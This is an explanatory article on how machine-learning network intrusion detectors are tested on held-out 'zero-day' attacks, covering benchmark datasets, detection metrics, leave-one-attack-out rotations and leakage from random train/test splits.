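# Testing Machine-Learning Intrusion Detectors on Unseen Attacks: Single-Dataset Splits and Held-Out Attacks That Are Not New

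## Intrusion detectors, benchmark datasets and two meanings of "zero-day"

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Organisations use these systems because they cannot prevent every break-in and want to notice the ones that succeed. For more than two decades, researchers have also built detectors with machine learning, training a model on recorded traffic instead of writing rules by hand. Many claim that their models catch "zero-day" attacks, meaning attacks that nobody has seen before. They usually test this by leaving one kind of attack out of the training data and measuring how much of it the model flags. How much this test proves depends heavily on the recorded traffic and on what "zero-day" means.

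### From packets to a verdict

Computers send data in packets, small chunks that each carry an address header and some content. Detectors once relied on reading the content, but encryption now hides much of it. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) trace how this pushed the field towards flows in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. A flow is one record summarising a connection between two machines. Five values identify it: the two addresses, the two port numbers (which mark the service in use) and the protocol.

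CICFlowMeter, a free program from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick, makes such records. The institute explains the procedure on the page *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*. The first packet sets the "forward" direction, and the program then gathers the later packets of the same connection in both directions. A TCP flow ends when one side closes the connection. UDP has no closing step, so a UDP flow ends after a set period, such as 600 seconds. For each flow, the program writes one line with more than 80 features, such as duration, packet counts, packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

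Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine at 203.0.113.7 tries one password on a server's SSH service, which administrators use for remote login. Over 2.0 seconds it sends 13 packets totalling 1,950 bytes, the server returns 11 packets totalling 2,750 bytes, and the connection closes. The flow record holds a duration of 2.0 seconds, a mean packet size of 150 bytes forward and 250 bytes backward, 12 packets per second, 2,350 bytes per second, and several dozen other numbers. It does not include the password. It also does not show that the same machine made 400 similar attempts in the same minute, because each attempt is recorded on a separate line.

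Researchers usually remove some fields from each record before training. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, dropped the addresses, port numbers and timestamps, which a model could otherwise memorise, and kept 82 numeric features.

A signature detector compares traffic with a list of known attack patterns, such as addresses, domain names or strings of bytes. It would catch the invented flow if 203.0.113.7 were already on a blocklist, or if somebody had written a rule that counts SSH connections per minute. Signature detectors can also detect some unfamiliar attacks. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that tested Snort, a widely used signature system, on 356 attacks. Of these, 183 exploited vulnerabilities that Snort's rules did not cover, and Snort detected 17% of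 those 183.

An anomaly detector learns from benign traffic only. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a flow's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it is trained only on benign flows, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alert. The invented flow might have an error of 0.031, below the threshold of 0.045, and so raise no alert, because a short, failed SSH login looks much like an administrator mistyping a password. In principle, every attack is new to such a detector, so it isn't biased towards particular types. However, it also flags benign traffic unlike the traffic it was trained on. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, judge that this produces too many false alarms for practical use.

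A supervised classifier trains on benign flows and labelled attack flows. It scores each new flow and raises an alert if the score exceeds a chosen threshold, called the operating point. Zaro sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from a separate batch of benign flows, so about 1% of benign flows score above it. If the training data included plenty of SSH password guessing, the classifier might score the invented flow 0.94 against a threshold of 0.60 and raise an alert. Some designs mix the two approaches. Wilkie and colleagues train on both benign and malicious flows, but their model learns only what benign traffic looks like and scores a new flow by its distance from the benign centre.

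### The benchmark datasets

A classifier needs labelled traffic, which is rarely available from real networks. Captures from a working company contain private data, and even experts struggle to tell which flows were attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) reviewed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and found that most come from laboratory testbeds, where the researchers launch the attacks themselves and so know the labels. Five of these datasets appear repeatedly in the literature on unseen attacks.

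The oldest, KDD Cup 99, grew out of a 1998 evaluation programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to the task description in the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, MIT Lincoln Labs built a network that imitated a US Air Force local network, attacked it repeatedly and recorded nine weeks of traffic. A 1999 data-mining competition used about five million connection records from the first seven weeks for training and about two million for testing. OpenML, an online dataset repository, lists four attack categories: denial of service, unauthorised access from a remote machine (such as password guessing), unauthorised gain of administrator rights, and probing (such as port scans). The training data contain 24 attack types and the test data add 14 that are absent from training, so the field's first big benchmark already included a test on unseen attacks. The task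 description also includes a caution that some intrusion experts believe most novel attacks are variants of known ones.

NSL-KDD is a cleaned selection from the same records. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) proposed it after finding that the original gave a very poor evaluation of anomaly detectors, partly because huge numbers of records were repeated and partly because many were easy to classify. According to the University of New Brunswick, the team trained seven learning methods three times each, and all 21 resulting models correctly classified about 98% of the training records and 86% of the test records.

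UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015 and was made at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales with IXIA PerfectStorm, a commercial traffic generator. It has 2,540,044 records with 49 features, and nine attack classes: fuzzers (which bombard a program with random input), analysis, backdoors, denial of service, exploits, generic, reconnaissance, shellcode and worms. UNSW also publishes a split of 175,341 training and 82,332 test records. The dataset's makers describe the benign part as real modern activity, but the *UNSW-NB15* summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE classes it as synthetic and says the recording covers 31 hours on fewer than 45 machines. *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Lotfi and Lotfi, 2025) counts 215,481 generic attack records but only 174 worm records.

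CIC-IDS2017 covers one working week, from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Sharafaldin, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018), in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, built a victim network of servers and desktop computers and a separate attacking network, and had software imitate the web, email and file-transfer habits of 25 users. Monday is purely benign. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page gives a timetable for the rest:

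| Day | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Tuesday | Password guessing against FTP (file transfer), then SSH, with the tool Patator |
| Wednesday | Denial of service with Slowloris, Slowhttptest, Hulk and GoldenEye; Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL |
| Thursday | Web attacks (password guessing, cross-site scripting, SQL injection); infiltration through a malicious download |
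| Friday | Ares botnet; port scans; distributed denial of service from three machines |

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is the larger successor, made by the same institute with Canada's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. The test network ran on Amazon's cloud, where 50 machines attacked a fictional organisation with 420 computers and 30 servers in five departments. The attack schedule runs from 14 February to 2 March 2018. Many of the tools, including Patator, Hulk and Ares, were also used the year before. The additions include the banking malware Zeus and the flooding tool HOIC. Heartbleed is on the list of scenarios but not in the schedule.

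Later researchers found errors in several of these datasets, and corrected versions exist; Zaro worked from a corrected CIC-IDS2017.

### How researchers score a detector

To test a model, researchers divide the flows into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they score it. This is the train/test split. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 attack flows and 20,000 benign ones, and the detector gives these invented results:

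| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Benign flows | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attack flows that the detector flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags, here 200 of 20,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real attacks, here 600 of 800, or 75%. For the same detector, precision falls as attacks become a smaller share of the traffic.

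Papers often report accuracy too, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly. In the example, accuracy is 20,400 of 21,000, or 97.1%, even though the detector missed two in five attack flows. A detector that never raised an alert would reach 95.2%.

These four numbers all change when the threshold moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Zaro points out that AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would use. If every attack flow scores higher than exactly 95% of the benign flows, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet at a threshold that flags only 1% of benign flows, the detector catches none of the attacks, because the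 top 5% of benign flows all outscore them.

### Two meanings of "zero-day"

In everyday security work, "zero-day" has a strict meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *zero day attack* defines it as "an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". Defenders have had zero days to repair the flaw. Analysts who track such cases count vulnerabilities. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of the Google Threat Intelligence Group, counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

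Much of the machine-learning literature uses "zero-day attack" to mean any attack class absent from the training data. Wilkie and colleagues equate it with "a new attack class". Sarhan and colleagues introduce zero-day attacks as exploits of vulnerabilities unknown to administrators, but then simulate one by deleting a class from a benchmark's training data. Zaro is more careful, reserving the term for attack families (groups of attacks with the same aim and general method) absent from training and calling a test on them a proxy. Zaro also notes that some authors apply "zero-day" to known attacks altered slightly to evade a detector.

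Lotfi and Lotfi show how much the two meanings can differ. They worked with about half of UNSW-NB15 and treated its four rarest classes (worms, shellcode, backdoor and analysis) as zero-day attacks. These classes made up 2,649 of the 74,964 attack records. A commercial traffic generator had produced all of them, so somebody had already understood each attack well enough to program it, and the attacks were new only to the classifier.

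*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) uses "zero-day" more loosely. Its evaluation labels a flow as zero-day when the flow's distance, by the method's own measure, reaches a threshold set at the 80th percentile. The paper reports 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks, but the labels behind that figure are based on distance, not on whether anyone knew of the vulnerability.

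An attack can be a zero-day in one sense and not in the other. CIC-IDS2017 includes Heartbleed attacks on a deliberately installed vulnerable version of OpenSSL, although the flaw had been public since 2014. If a classifier is trained without those flows, Heartbleed is a zero-day attack in the machine-learning sense. Conversely, an attacker might use a secret flaw to get into a server and then scan the network exactly as thousands of others have. That is a zero-day attack in the strict sense, but much of its traffic may resemble flows the classifier trained on.

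### What documented zero-day attacks looked like

In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) set out to study how often the opposite case occurs, using three collections of incidents. They compiled the first themselves, gathering 42 zero-day attacks from a four-year period from public sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database and security companies' research pages. The second is a list of zero-day exploits discovered in real use, kept by Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, with 380 records from 2014 to 2025. The third is the catalogue of the website zero-day.cz, with 892 records going back to 2006. Many records appear in more than one place, and they count 937 unique ones.

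They concluded that the novelty in the 42 incidents lay in the vulnerability, and that most of the attacks then followed familiar patterns. They illustrate this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library for Java programs. An attacker could send text which, once the library logged it, made the server fetch and run the attacker's code. Running code on someone else's server is one of attackers' oldest goals, but nobody had recognised that a logging library offered a way to do it. The flaw had been in affected systems for more than eight years.

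Memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite its own memory, accounts for 268 of the 380 Project Zero records, about 71%. Flaws in a program's logic or design come second. About 17% of the study's own 42 cases involved hardware, whereas the two larger collections list only software flaws.

Jibunoh and colleagues base their criticism of machine-learning research on this. Incident reports describe unknown vulnerabilities, while many detectors look for unfamiliar behaviour in traffic, on the assumption that a zero-day attack will produce it. A detector may be good at finding unfamiliar behaviour and still miss an attack whose traffic looks ordinary, so they consider many zero-day claims overstated. They would rather see effort go into finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

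The argument about terminology is sound, but the evidence for it is thinner than the total of 937 records suggests, because the paper judges novelty only on 42 incidents that its authors chose themselves. The paper's definition of a zero-day attack also requires an unknown vulnerability, and the two catalogues include only exploited flaws. The finding that every case involved a new vulnerability therefore follows largely from how the lists were compiled. The authors sorted the records by type of flaw using ChatGPT and then checked the labels by hand, which affects the share of each type more than the main conclusion.

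All three collections also omit attacks that nobody detected. Project Zero describes its list as covering publicly known cases of detected exploits, and Google (2023) cautioned that counts of detected and disclosed zero-days are a poor indicator of the state of security. Some attacks may have gone undetected because they behave unusually or quietly, so the share of familiar behaviour could be lower among all zero-day attacks than among the documented ones.

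The most serious gap for anyone interested in detectors is that Jibunoh and colleagues examined no network traffic. Their claim that attacks such as Heartbleed often look statistically normal is plausible, but they did not measure it. The common benchmarks offer little help. After cleaning CIC-IDS2017, Zaro had 11 Heartbleed flows, too few to evaluate. Some of Jibunoh and colleagues' supporting arguments are weaker. They remark that no machine-learning detector reported Log4Shell during its eight hidden years, but a NIDS detects attacks, and a flaw that nobody is exploiting produces no attack traffic. They also infer from quick patching that many so-called zero-day detections happened after disclosure, but the date of a patch does not show when or how anyone detected an attack. One of the figures they cite is also wrong as printed, since 63 of 344 vulnerabilities is 18%, not 47.7%.

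Their central observation also partly favours classifiers. If attackers who hold a secret vulnerability go on to behave in familiar ways, a model trained on that behaviour might catch them at the later steps without knowing anything about the flaw. Whether it would is an empirical question about traffic, and leaving out an attack class gives only indirect evidence, because the left-out class usually differs from the training attacks in its tool or target and seldom involves a flaw that was unknown at the time.

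The invented SSH flow is an example of password guessing, which exploits no software flaw and so can hardly be a zero-day attack by NIST's definition. Suppose a researcher deletes all SSH guessing from the training data of CIC-IDS2017, retrains the classifier, and finds that it still scores such flows 0.94. Many papers would count that as catching a zero-day. But FTP guessing stayed in the training data, and it came from the same tool, against the same server, on the same day, so it is unclear whether the result shows that the classifier can detect new kinds of attack.

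## How a held-out-attack test is run, and what its score measures

A leave-one-attack-out test is a common way to support a claim about unseen attacks. Researchers remove one attack class, such as SSH password guessing, from the training data and use it only to test the classifier. This class is called the held-out attack. The full test repeats the process for every attack class.

### The procedure step by step

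Let b stand for benign traffic, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for the n attack classes in a dataset, and aₖ for the class held out on a given turn. Sarhan and colleagues set out the procedure formally for UNSW-NB15. It runs as follows:

1. Divide the labelled flows into a training set and a test set that share no flow.
2. Choose an attack class aₖ and delete all its flows from the training set. The training classes are now {b, a₁, …, aₙ} without aₖ.
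3. Train a classifier on what remains to give one of two verdicts, benign or attack.
4. Run the classifier on the test set, which still contains every class, including aₖ.
5. Count the aₖ flows that the classifier flags (TPₖ) and misses (FNₖ). The detection rate on aₖ is TPₖ / (TPₖ + FNₖ).
6. Put aₖ back, delete the next class and train a new model from scratch. Continue until every attack class has had its turn.

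UNSW-NB15 has nine attack classes, so holding out each in turn gives nine models and nine detection rates. Sarhan and colleagues call the figure in step 5 the Zero-day Detection Rate, which is the ordinary detection rate for the held-out class alone. It does not include false alarms or results on the attack classes kept in training. If the test set holds 3,000 SSH guessing flows and the classifier flags 2,700, the rate is 90%, whether the classifier also flags ten benign flows or ten thousand.

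Researchers often set aside a validation set for choosing settings such as the size of the model. The held-out class has to be removed from this set too, or they will pick settings that suit an attack that is supposed to be unseen. This would be leakage, where information about the test data reaches the model through training data, features or tuning. Aisida's master's thesis, *Zero-Day Attack Detection Framework for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), removes the class from both the training and validation sets. However, Aisida selected the features before the rotation began, partly by how well they separated attacks from benign flows, so each held-out attack had already influenced the features of the model later tested on it.

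Sarhan and colleagues borrow their terms from zero-shot learning, in which a model receives a description of a class instead of examples. Their classifiers received no description of the held-out attack and trained in the ordinary way on the other classes, so the test measures how well ordinary training generalizes to the held-out attack.

### Nine detection rates and their average

Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps from the data, then tested a random forest of 50 decision trees and a neural network with two hidden layers. Each tree in the forest classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and the forest combines the trees' votes.

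They also ran the whole test on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, which the University of Queensland made from the same recorded packets. Its 43 features are in NetFlow, a widely used format for the flow records that routers export. The table gives the percentage of each class that the classifiers detected when that class was held out.

| Held-out class | Neural network, original features | Random forest, original features | Random forest, NetFlow features |
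|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Backdoor | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Shellcode | 97.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Denial of service | 92.8 | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Reconnaissance | 91.8 | 89.1 | 99.6 |
| Exploits | 90.3 | 94.4 | 59.3 |
| Analysis | 84.4 | 81.4 | 88.0 |
| Generic | 95.9 | 59.1 | 99.1 |
| Fuzzers | 20.1 | 14.8 | 51.3 |
| Average of the nine | 85.5 | 80.7 | 87.4 |

On the original features, both classifiers caught nearly every worm and backdoor flow but missed at least four in five fuzzer flows. These differences are lost in the averages, which were 80.7% for the random forest and 85.5% for the neural network. Without Fuzzers, the averages would be 88.9% and 93.7%. The neural network's lead of about five points comes mostly from the Generic class, and the random forest did better on four of the nine classes.

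The average also weights every class equally, so the tiny Worms class counts as much as the huge Generic class. It would predict the detection rate for the next new attack only if that attack were drawn at random from these nine classes. But attackers choose their methods, and the detector would miss most of an attack that used something like a fuzzer.

A low detection rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate the classifier reaches with the class in training. Sarhan and colleagues also measured this. Holding out Fuzzers lowered both models' detection rates by about 70 percentage points, and holding out Reconnaissance lowered them by about 10. The random forest caught every Generic flow when it had trained on that class and 59% when it had not. Models trained on Fuzzers can therefore detect them in flow records, so the low score reflects a failure to generalize from other attacks.

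The choice of features matters about as much as the choice of attack. Switching to NetFlow features computed from the same packets raised the random forest's detection rate on held-out Fuzzers from 15% to 51%, but lowered its rate on Exploits from 94% to 59%. Sarhan and colleagues present the NetFlow version as an improvement because the averages rose by about seven points. But an organisation worried about exploits would have been worse off with it, since the neural network's rate on them also fell, by 9 points.

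### Why accuracy stays high when the detector misses the attack

The random forest's overall accuracy on the original features was 96.9% in the Fuzzers run and between 96.9% and 99.3% across all nine runs. The reported figures for the Fuzzers run fit a test set in which about 7.1% of flows are attacks, or 7,100 attacks and 92,900 benign flows in every 100,000. The classifier caught 57.6% of all attacks, known and held out together, so it missed about 3,010. It also wrongly flagged 0.06% of benign flows, or about 56. That makes roughly 3,070 errors in 100,000 flows, which is an accuracy of 96.9%. A program that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 92.9% on the same flows.

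The 7.1% is odd, because Sarhan and colleagues put the share of attacks in UNSW-NB15 at 12.65% and write that they used the complete dataset. They don't explain the difference, so readers can't work out from the dataset's published totals how many fuzzer flows the models missed.

The AUC column in their results describes a single threshold, so it does not have the threshold-free meaning of AUROC. Its printed values agree, to within 0.01, with the midpoint between the detection rate and the share of benign flows passed. For the random forest's Fuzzers run, the printed AUC is 0.79 and the midpoint is (57.6 + 99.9) / 2 = 78.8%. Software returns this midpoint when it receives final verdicts instead of scores. The column also covers the whole test set, including the known attacks.

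Aisida later ran the same rotation on UNSW-NB15, also with a random forest of 50 trees, and reported a detection rate of 100% on held-out Fuzzers, compared with 15% in the earlier study. The two studies used different features, and Aisida weighted the rarer classes more heavily during training, which makes a model more likely to raise an alert.

Aisida's results tables give an F1 score of 0.985 but no false-positive rate. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it is averaged over benign and attack flows in proportion to their numbers. If the test set kept the dataset's mix of traffic and the model caught every attack, that score implies false alarms on about 1.7% of benign flows, nearly 30 times the rate in Sarhan and colleagues' Fuzzers run. Part of the gap between the 15% and 100% detection rates may therefore come from a difference in thresholds, and neither figure is a general detection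 rate for unseen fuzzers.

### Training on benign traffic only

Hindy, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection*, avoided the rotation by using one model for every attack class. They trained an autoencoder on 75% of the benign flows in CIC-IDS2017 and kept the other 25% to measure false alarms. They also selected and scaled the features using only benign flows, which prevents the leakage that Aisida did not rule out.

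Their autoencoder compressed 18 features into nine numbers, and they tried several thresholds for the reconstruction error. The table gives the percentage of flows flagged at three of those thresholds.

| Traffic | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (false alarms) | 4.8 | 9.5 | 18.9 |
| Distributed denial of service | 92.2 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Port scan | 28.4 | 75.2 | 98.5 |
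| SSH password guessing | 8.4 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| FTP password guessing | 5.3 | 6.7 | 82.8 |
| SQL injection | 16.7 | 22.2 | 27.8 |

In their conclusions, Hindy and colleagues cite detection rates of 99.67% for distributed denial of service and 98.47% for port scans. Both figures come from the lowest threshold, where the detector also flags about 18.9% of benign flows. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would mean about 189,000 false alarms daily. At the threshold of 0.15, the detector still flags about 5% of benign flows and catches only 28% of port-scan flows. The abstract gives a detection range of 75–98% for CIC-IDS2017, but even at the lowest threshold the detector caught only 28% of SQL injection flows and 39% of flows from the denial-of-service tool Slowhttptest.

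Unlike the rotation, this design leaves no attacks in the training data, so the detector's score cannot come from having trained on a similar attack. The score measures how different an attack looks from the benign traffic, given these features and this test network. A flood of connections is easy to spot, but a single failed login looks almost normal, so detection rates for password guessing jump from single figures to about 80% only when the threshold is low enough to flag a good deal of benign traffic too.

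In *Utilising Flow Aggregation to Classify Benign Imitating Attacks* (2021), the same team acknowledged that attacks which mimic benign behaviour had very low detection rates in the earlier work. They added features that summarise groups of flows and found high detection rates for all the attacks. Such features can reveal repeated attempts that do not show up in a single flow record.

*FlowerSec* (2026), a study of attacks on wireless sensor networks, directly compares the two designs. A supervised model trained on the other attacks caught 0.8% of held-out flooding traffic, in which an attacker swamps the network with messages. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic caught 96.4%.

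The supervised model did much better on blackhole attacks, in which a compromised node drops the packets it should pass on. It caught 89.4% of them, which the paper attributes to training on other packet-dropping attacks, including grayhole attacks, in which the node drops only some packets. When grayhole attacks were held out and blackhole attacks were in training, the model caught only 41.4% of grayhole traffic. Training on one attack may therefore help a classifier detect a similar attack more than the reverse, perhaps because dropping all packets is an extreme form of dropping some.

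### Attack types that appear only in the test file

NSL-KDD kept the test-only attack types of KDD Cup 99, so a researcher can train one model on the training file and compare its detection rates on the known and the new types. In October 2026, Severo, Quincozes and Dias did this in *Jev-IDS* with 2,000 flows from the test file. Of these, 874 were benign and 1,126 were attacks, including 300 of types absent from training.

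A random forest trained on the full training file caught 76.4% of the known attack flows and 26.3% of the new ones. An isolation forest, which trains only on benign flows and flags any flow that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, caught 64.3% of the known attack flows and 57.3% of the new ones. Each raised about 20 false alarms on the 874 benign flows, so their detection rates can be compared directly. Training on the known attacks helped the random forest detect them, but it caught far fewer of the new ones than the isolation forest did.

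The attacks' novelty may not account for the whole drop. The UCI KDD Archive's task description for the parent dataset warns that the test data come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Even familiar attacks look somewhat different in the test file, which may be why a model trained on the full training file misses nearly a quarter of them.

Severo and colleagues focused mainly on two commercial models, Jev and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which they prompted with flow records as text. Jev returns probabilities instead of prose. Given one labelled example of each of the five traffic categories, Jev caught 74.7% of the new attack flows with about 43 false alarms, and Gemini caught 71.3% with about 57. A random forest trained on the same five examples caught every new attack but flagged about 764 of the 874 benign flows.

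A held-out attack is less certain to be new to the two commercial models than to the forests. Descriptions of the KDD attacks have been online for more than two decades, so a model trained on large amounts of text may well have learned about an attack type that was left out of its labelled examples.

Severo and colleagues count an attack as novel when its type name occurs in the test file but not in the training file. Counting the labels in the two full files gives 17 such types, three more than the original task description announced. They account for 3,750 of the 12,833 attack records in the test file, and eight of them make up nearly all of those 3,750. Names are a poor guide to novelty, because several of these eight types are clearly related to attack types in the training file.

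| Test-only type | Records | Nearest training type | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| mscan | 996 | satan, portsweep, ipsweep | Scanning machines for weak points |
| apache2 | 737 | back | Overloading a web server with abnormal requests |
| processtable | 685 | neptune (loosely) | Opening connections until the server can accept no more |
| snmpguess | 331 | guess_passwd | Guessing a password |
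| saint | 319 | satan | SAINT is a scanner developed from SATAN |
| mailbomb | 293 | None close | Flooding a mail server with messages |
| snmpgetattack | 178 | None close | Reading a device's settings with a stolen or guessed password |
| httptunnel | 133 | None close | Hiding traffic inside web requests |

The types mscan, apache2, snmpguess and saint each use a method close to that of a known attack, and they account for 2,383 of the 3,750 records, or 64%. The remark in the KDD task description that many novel attacks are variants of known ones therefore applies to most of these records.

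Yet the random forest missed about three-quarters of the new flows in the sample. Attacks that use similar methods can evidently produce different records. In guess_passwd, a training type, the attacker tries to log in to a remote machine, and KDD records include a count of failed logins that helps to detect this. Guessing an SNMP password means sending single messages to a network-management service, where there is no login to count. A person would call both password guessing, but a classifier that works from connection records has little information linking them. Defining new attacks by their labels therefore fails in two ways. Some "new" types are old attacks under another name, and some attacks that use an old method produce records unlike any training flow.

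NSL-KDD's one advantage over a rotation is that everyone has used the same split since 2009, so results from different papers are comparable. However, Fraunhofer FKIE advises using the dataset with reservations, if at all, partly because of its age.

### Sommer and Paxson: similarity is easier to learn than novelty

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, had given a general reason to expect such results. They asked why machine learning worked so well for recommending products, reading printed characters and filtering spam, but was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems. In the successful applications, they argued, the system has plenty of examples of every class and only has to decide which class a new item resembles most. Machine learning is good at finding activity similar to something it has already seen, without needing a precise description of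 that activity.

A system that searches for novel attacks has examples of benign traffic only and has to treat whatever differs from them as hostile. This works if the examples cover everything benign, which is the "closed world" in the title of Sommer and Paxson's paper. Real networks never meet this condition, because ordinary traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and from site to site. Much of what looks unfamiliar is therefore harmless, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Sommer and Paxson concluded that the technique is probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new kinds of attack.

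Their argument was based on experience rather than an experiment, and it predates most of the models in this field. Some later results support it. Sarhan and colleagues' classifiers were nearly useless on held-out Fuzzers, the *FlowerSec* classifier missed almost all flooding, and Hindy and colleagues' benign-only detector had high detection rates but raised many false alarms. The isolation forest in *Jev-IDS* is a partial counterexample, because it caught more than half of the new attack flows with about 2% false alarms. But its benign traffic came from a simulated network, which is closer to a closed world than a real network is.

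Detecting unseen attacks is still possible, since an attack through an unknown flaw may behave in familiar ways. But Sommer and Paxson's point means that anyone who reports such a detection should first check whether the attack resembled something in the training data.

### Why a high score does not settle the question

Wilkie and colleagues held two attack classes, SQL injection and Heartbleed, out of training on Lycos2017, a reprocessed version of CIC-IDS2017. An ordinary neural-network classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 on SQL injection but 0.072 on Heartbleed, meaning it ranked Heartbleed flows as less suspicious than benign ones about 93% of the time. The mean of the two scores, 0.534, is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing and hides the difference between them. An autoencoder did better on Heartbleed (0.995) than on SQL injection (0.686).

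The classifier's training data still included two other web attacks, password guessing through web forms and cross-site scripting. It included nothing similar to Heartbleed. A sibling attack is a training attack that closely resembles the held-out one in method or flow statistics, and siblings are the most likely explanation for the 0.996. The evidence is limited, because both classes are tiny and the smallest class in the dataset has only 11 flows. Still, if Wilkie and colleagues had held out only SQL injection, their classifier would have seemed excellent at detecting unseen attacks.

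A classifier that has learned what attacks in general look like will catch the held-out class, but so will one that has learned only to recognise a sibling of that class. Both get the same score, so it is a mistake to infer from the score alone that a classifier is of the first kind.

A high score on the held-out class is strong evidence of broad generalisation only if a classifier that does not generalise broadly would rarely reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a classifier a 20% chance of generalising broadly, and that a classifier that does so would score above 90% on the held-out class nine times in ten. If a sibling of that class stayed in training, a classifier that does not generalise broadly might still score above 90% eight times in ten. A score above 90% should then raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about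 22%. If no sibling stayed in training and a classifier that does not generalise broadly would score that high only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 69%.

Low scores are easier to interpret. A classifier that catches 0.8% of flooding does not generalise to flooding, at least with those features and that threshold. Comparing its score with that of a classifier trained on the same attack, as Sarhan and colleagues did, then shows whether the first classifier failed to generalise or flow records cannot reveal the attack at all.

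Sarhan and colleagues also compared feature distributions. For most of the classes their models detected well, the training and test data differed little, which suggests that many of the high detection rates came from resemblance to attacks still in training. In the SSH example, FTP guessing with the same tool stayed in the training data, so a 90% detection rate on SSH flows would barely change the reader's estimate from the starting 20%. Deleting the FTP flows as well and retraining would make the result much more informative.

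## Splitting the flows: random, by campaign or by time

Many papers split the flows between the training and test sets at random, often with 70% for training and 30% for testing. A random split works well when every record is a separate event, but a single run of an attack tool can produce thousands of flows that look almost alike. The test set can therefore contain near-copies of the training flows, even when no flow is in both sets.

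### A campaign of 1,000 flows

A campaign is one continuous execution of an attack with one tool. In a hypothetical campaign, a password guesser makes 1,000 attempts on one SSH server. Each attempt is a separate flow, but the server refuses them all in the same way, so the flows differ only slightly in size and timing. They might form 200 groups of five near-copies.

A random 70/30 split puts about 700 of these flows in training and 300 in testing. Each test flow has four near-copies, and each of those has a 30% chance of being in the test set too. The chance that all four are is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so about 99% of the test flows have a near-copy in training. For groups of size k, the share of test flows with a near-copy in training is 1 − 0.3ᵏ⁻¹, which is 70% for pairs and practically 100% for groups of 20.

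A program that stored the training flows and flagged anything close to one of them would catch about 298 of the 300 test flows. It would have learned nothing about password guessing in general, and it might miss a second campaign against a server that sends longer replies. The usual 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, 97.6% to 99.8%, assumes 300 independent trials, but here there was only one campaign.

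Real benchmarks have numbers close to the invented ones. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, grouped the flows of each attack class into clusters and compared random pairs within each cluster. A similarity of 1 means that the two flows have practically the same profile. In CIC-IDS2017, the average was 1.0 for SSH guessing, 0.98 for FTP guessing and 0.99 for port scans. Scores on this measure tend to be high, and 11 of the 12 general-purpose datasets used for comparison also scored 0.80 or more. A stricter measure is the share of sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.95. This was 100% in the most uniform cluster of SSH guessing flows, compared with a median of about 44% for the comparison datasets. Flood and colleagues conclude that a standard split of such data often amounts to training and testing on the same attack.

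### Exact copies, near-copies and conflicting labels

Exact copies are the easiest to find. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a flow's feature values, and two flows with the same hash are almost certainly identical. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) applied this method to 46.8 million records of attacks on internet-connected devices and found that 54.8% were repeats of another record. *Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis* (2026) measured the problem more directly by counting the test records that had an identical copy in the training or validation data, and found 2,365 out of 13,107 (18%).

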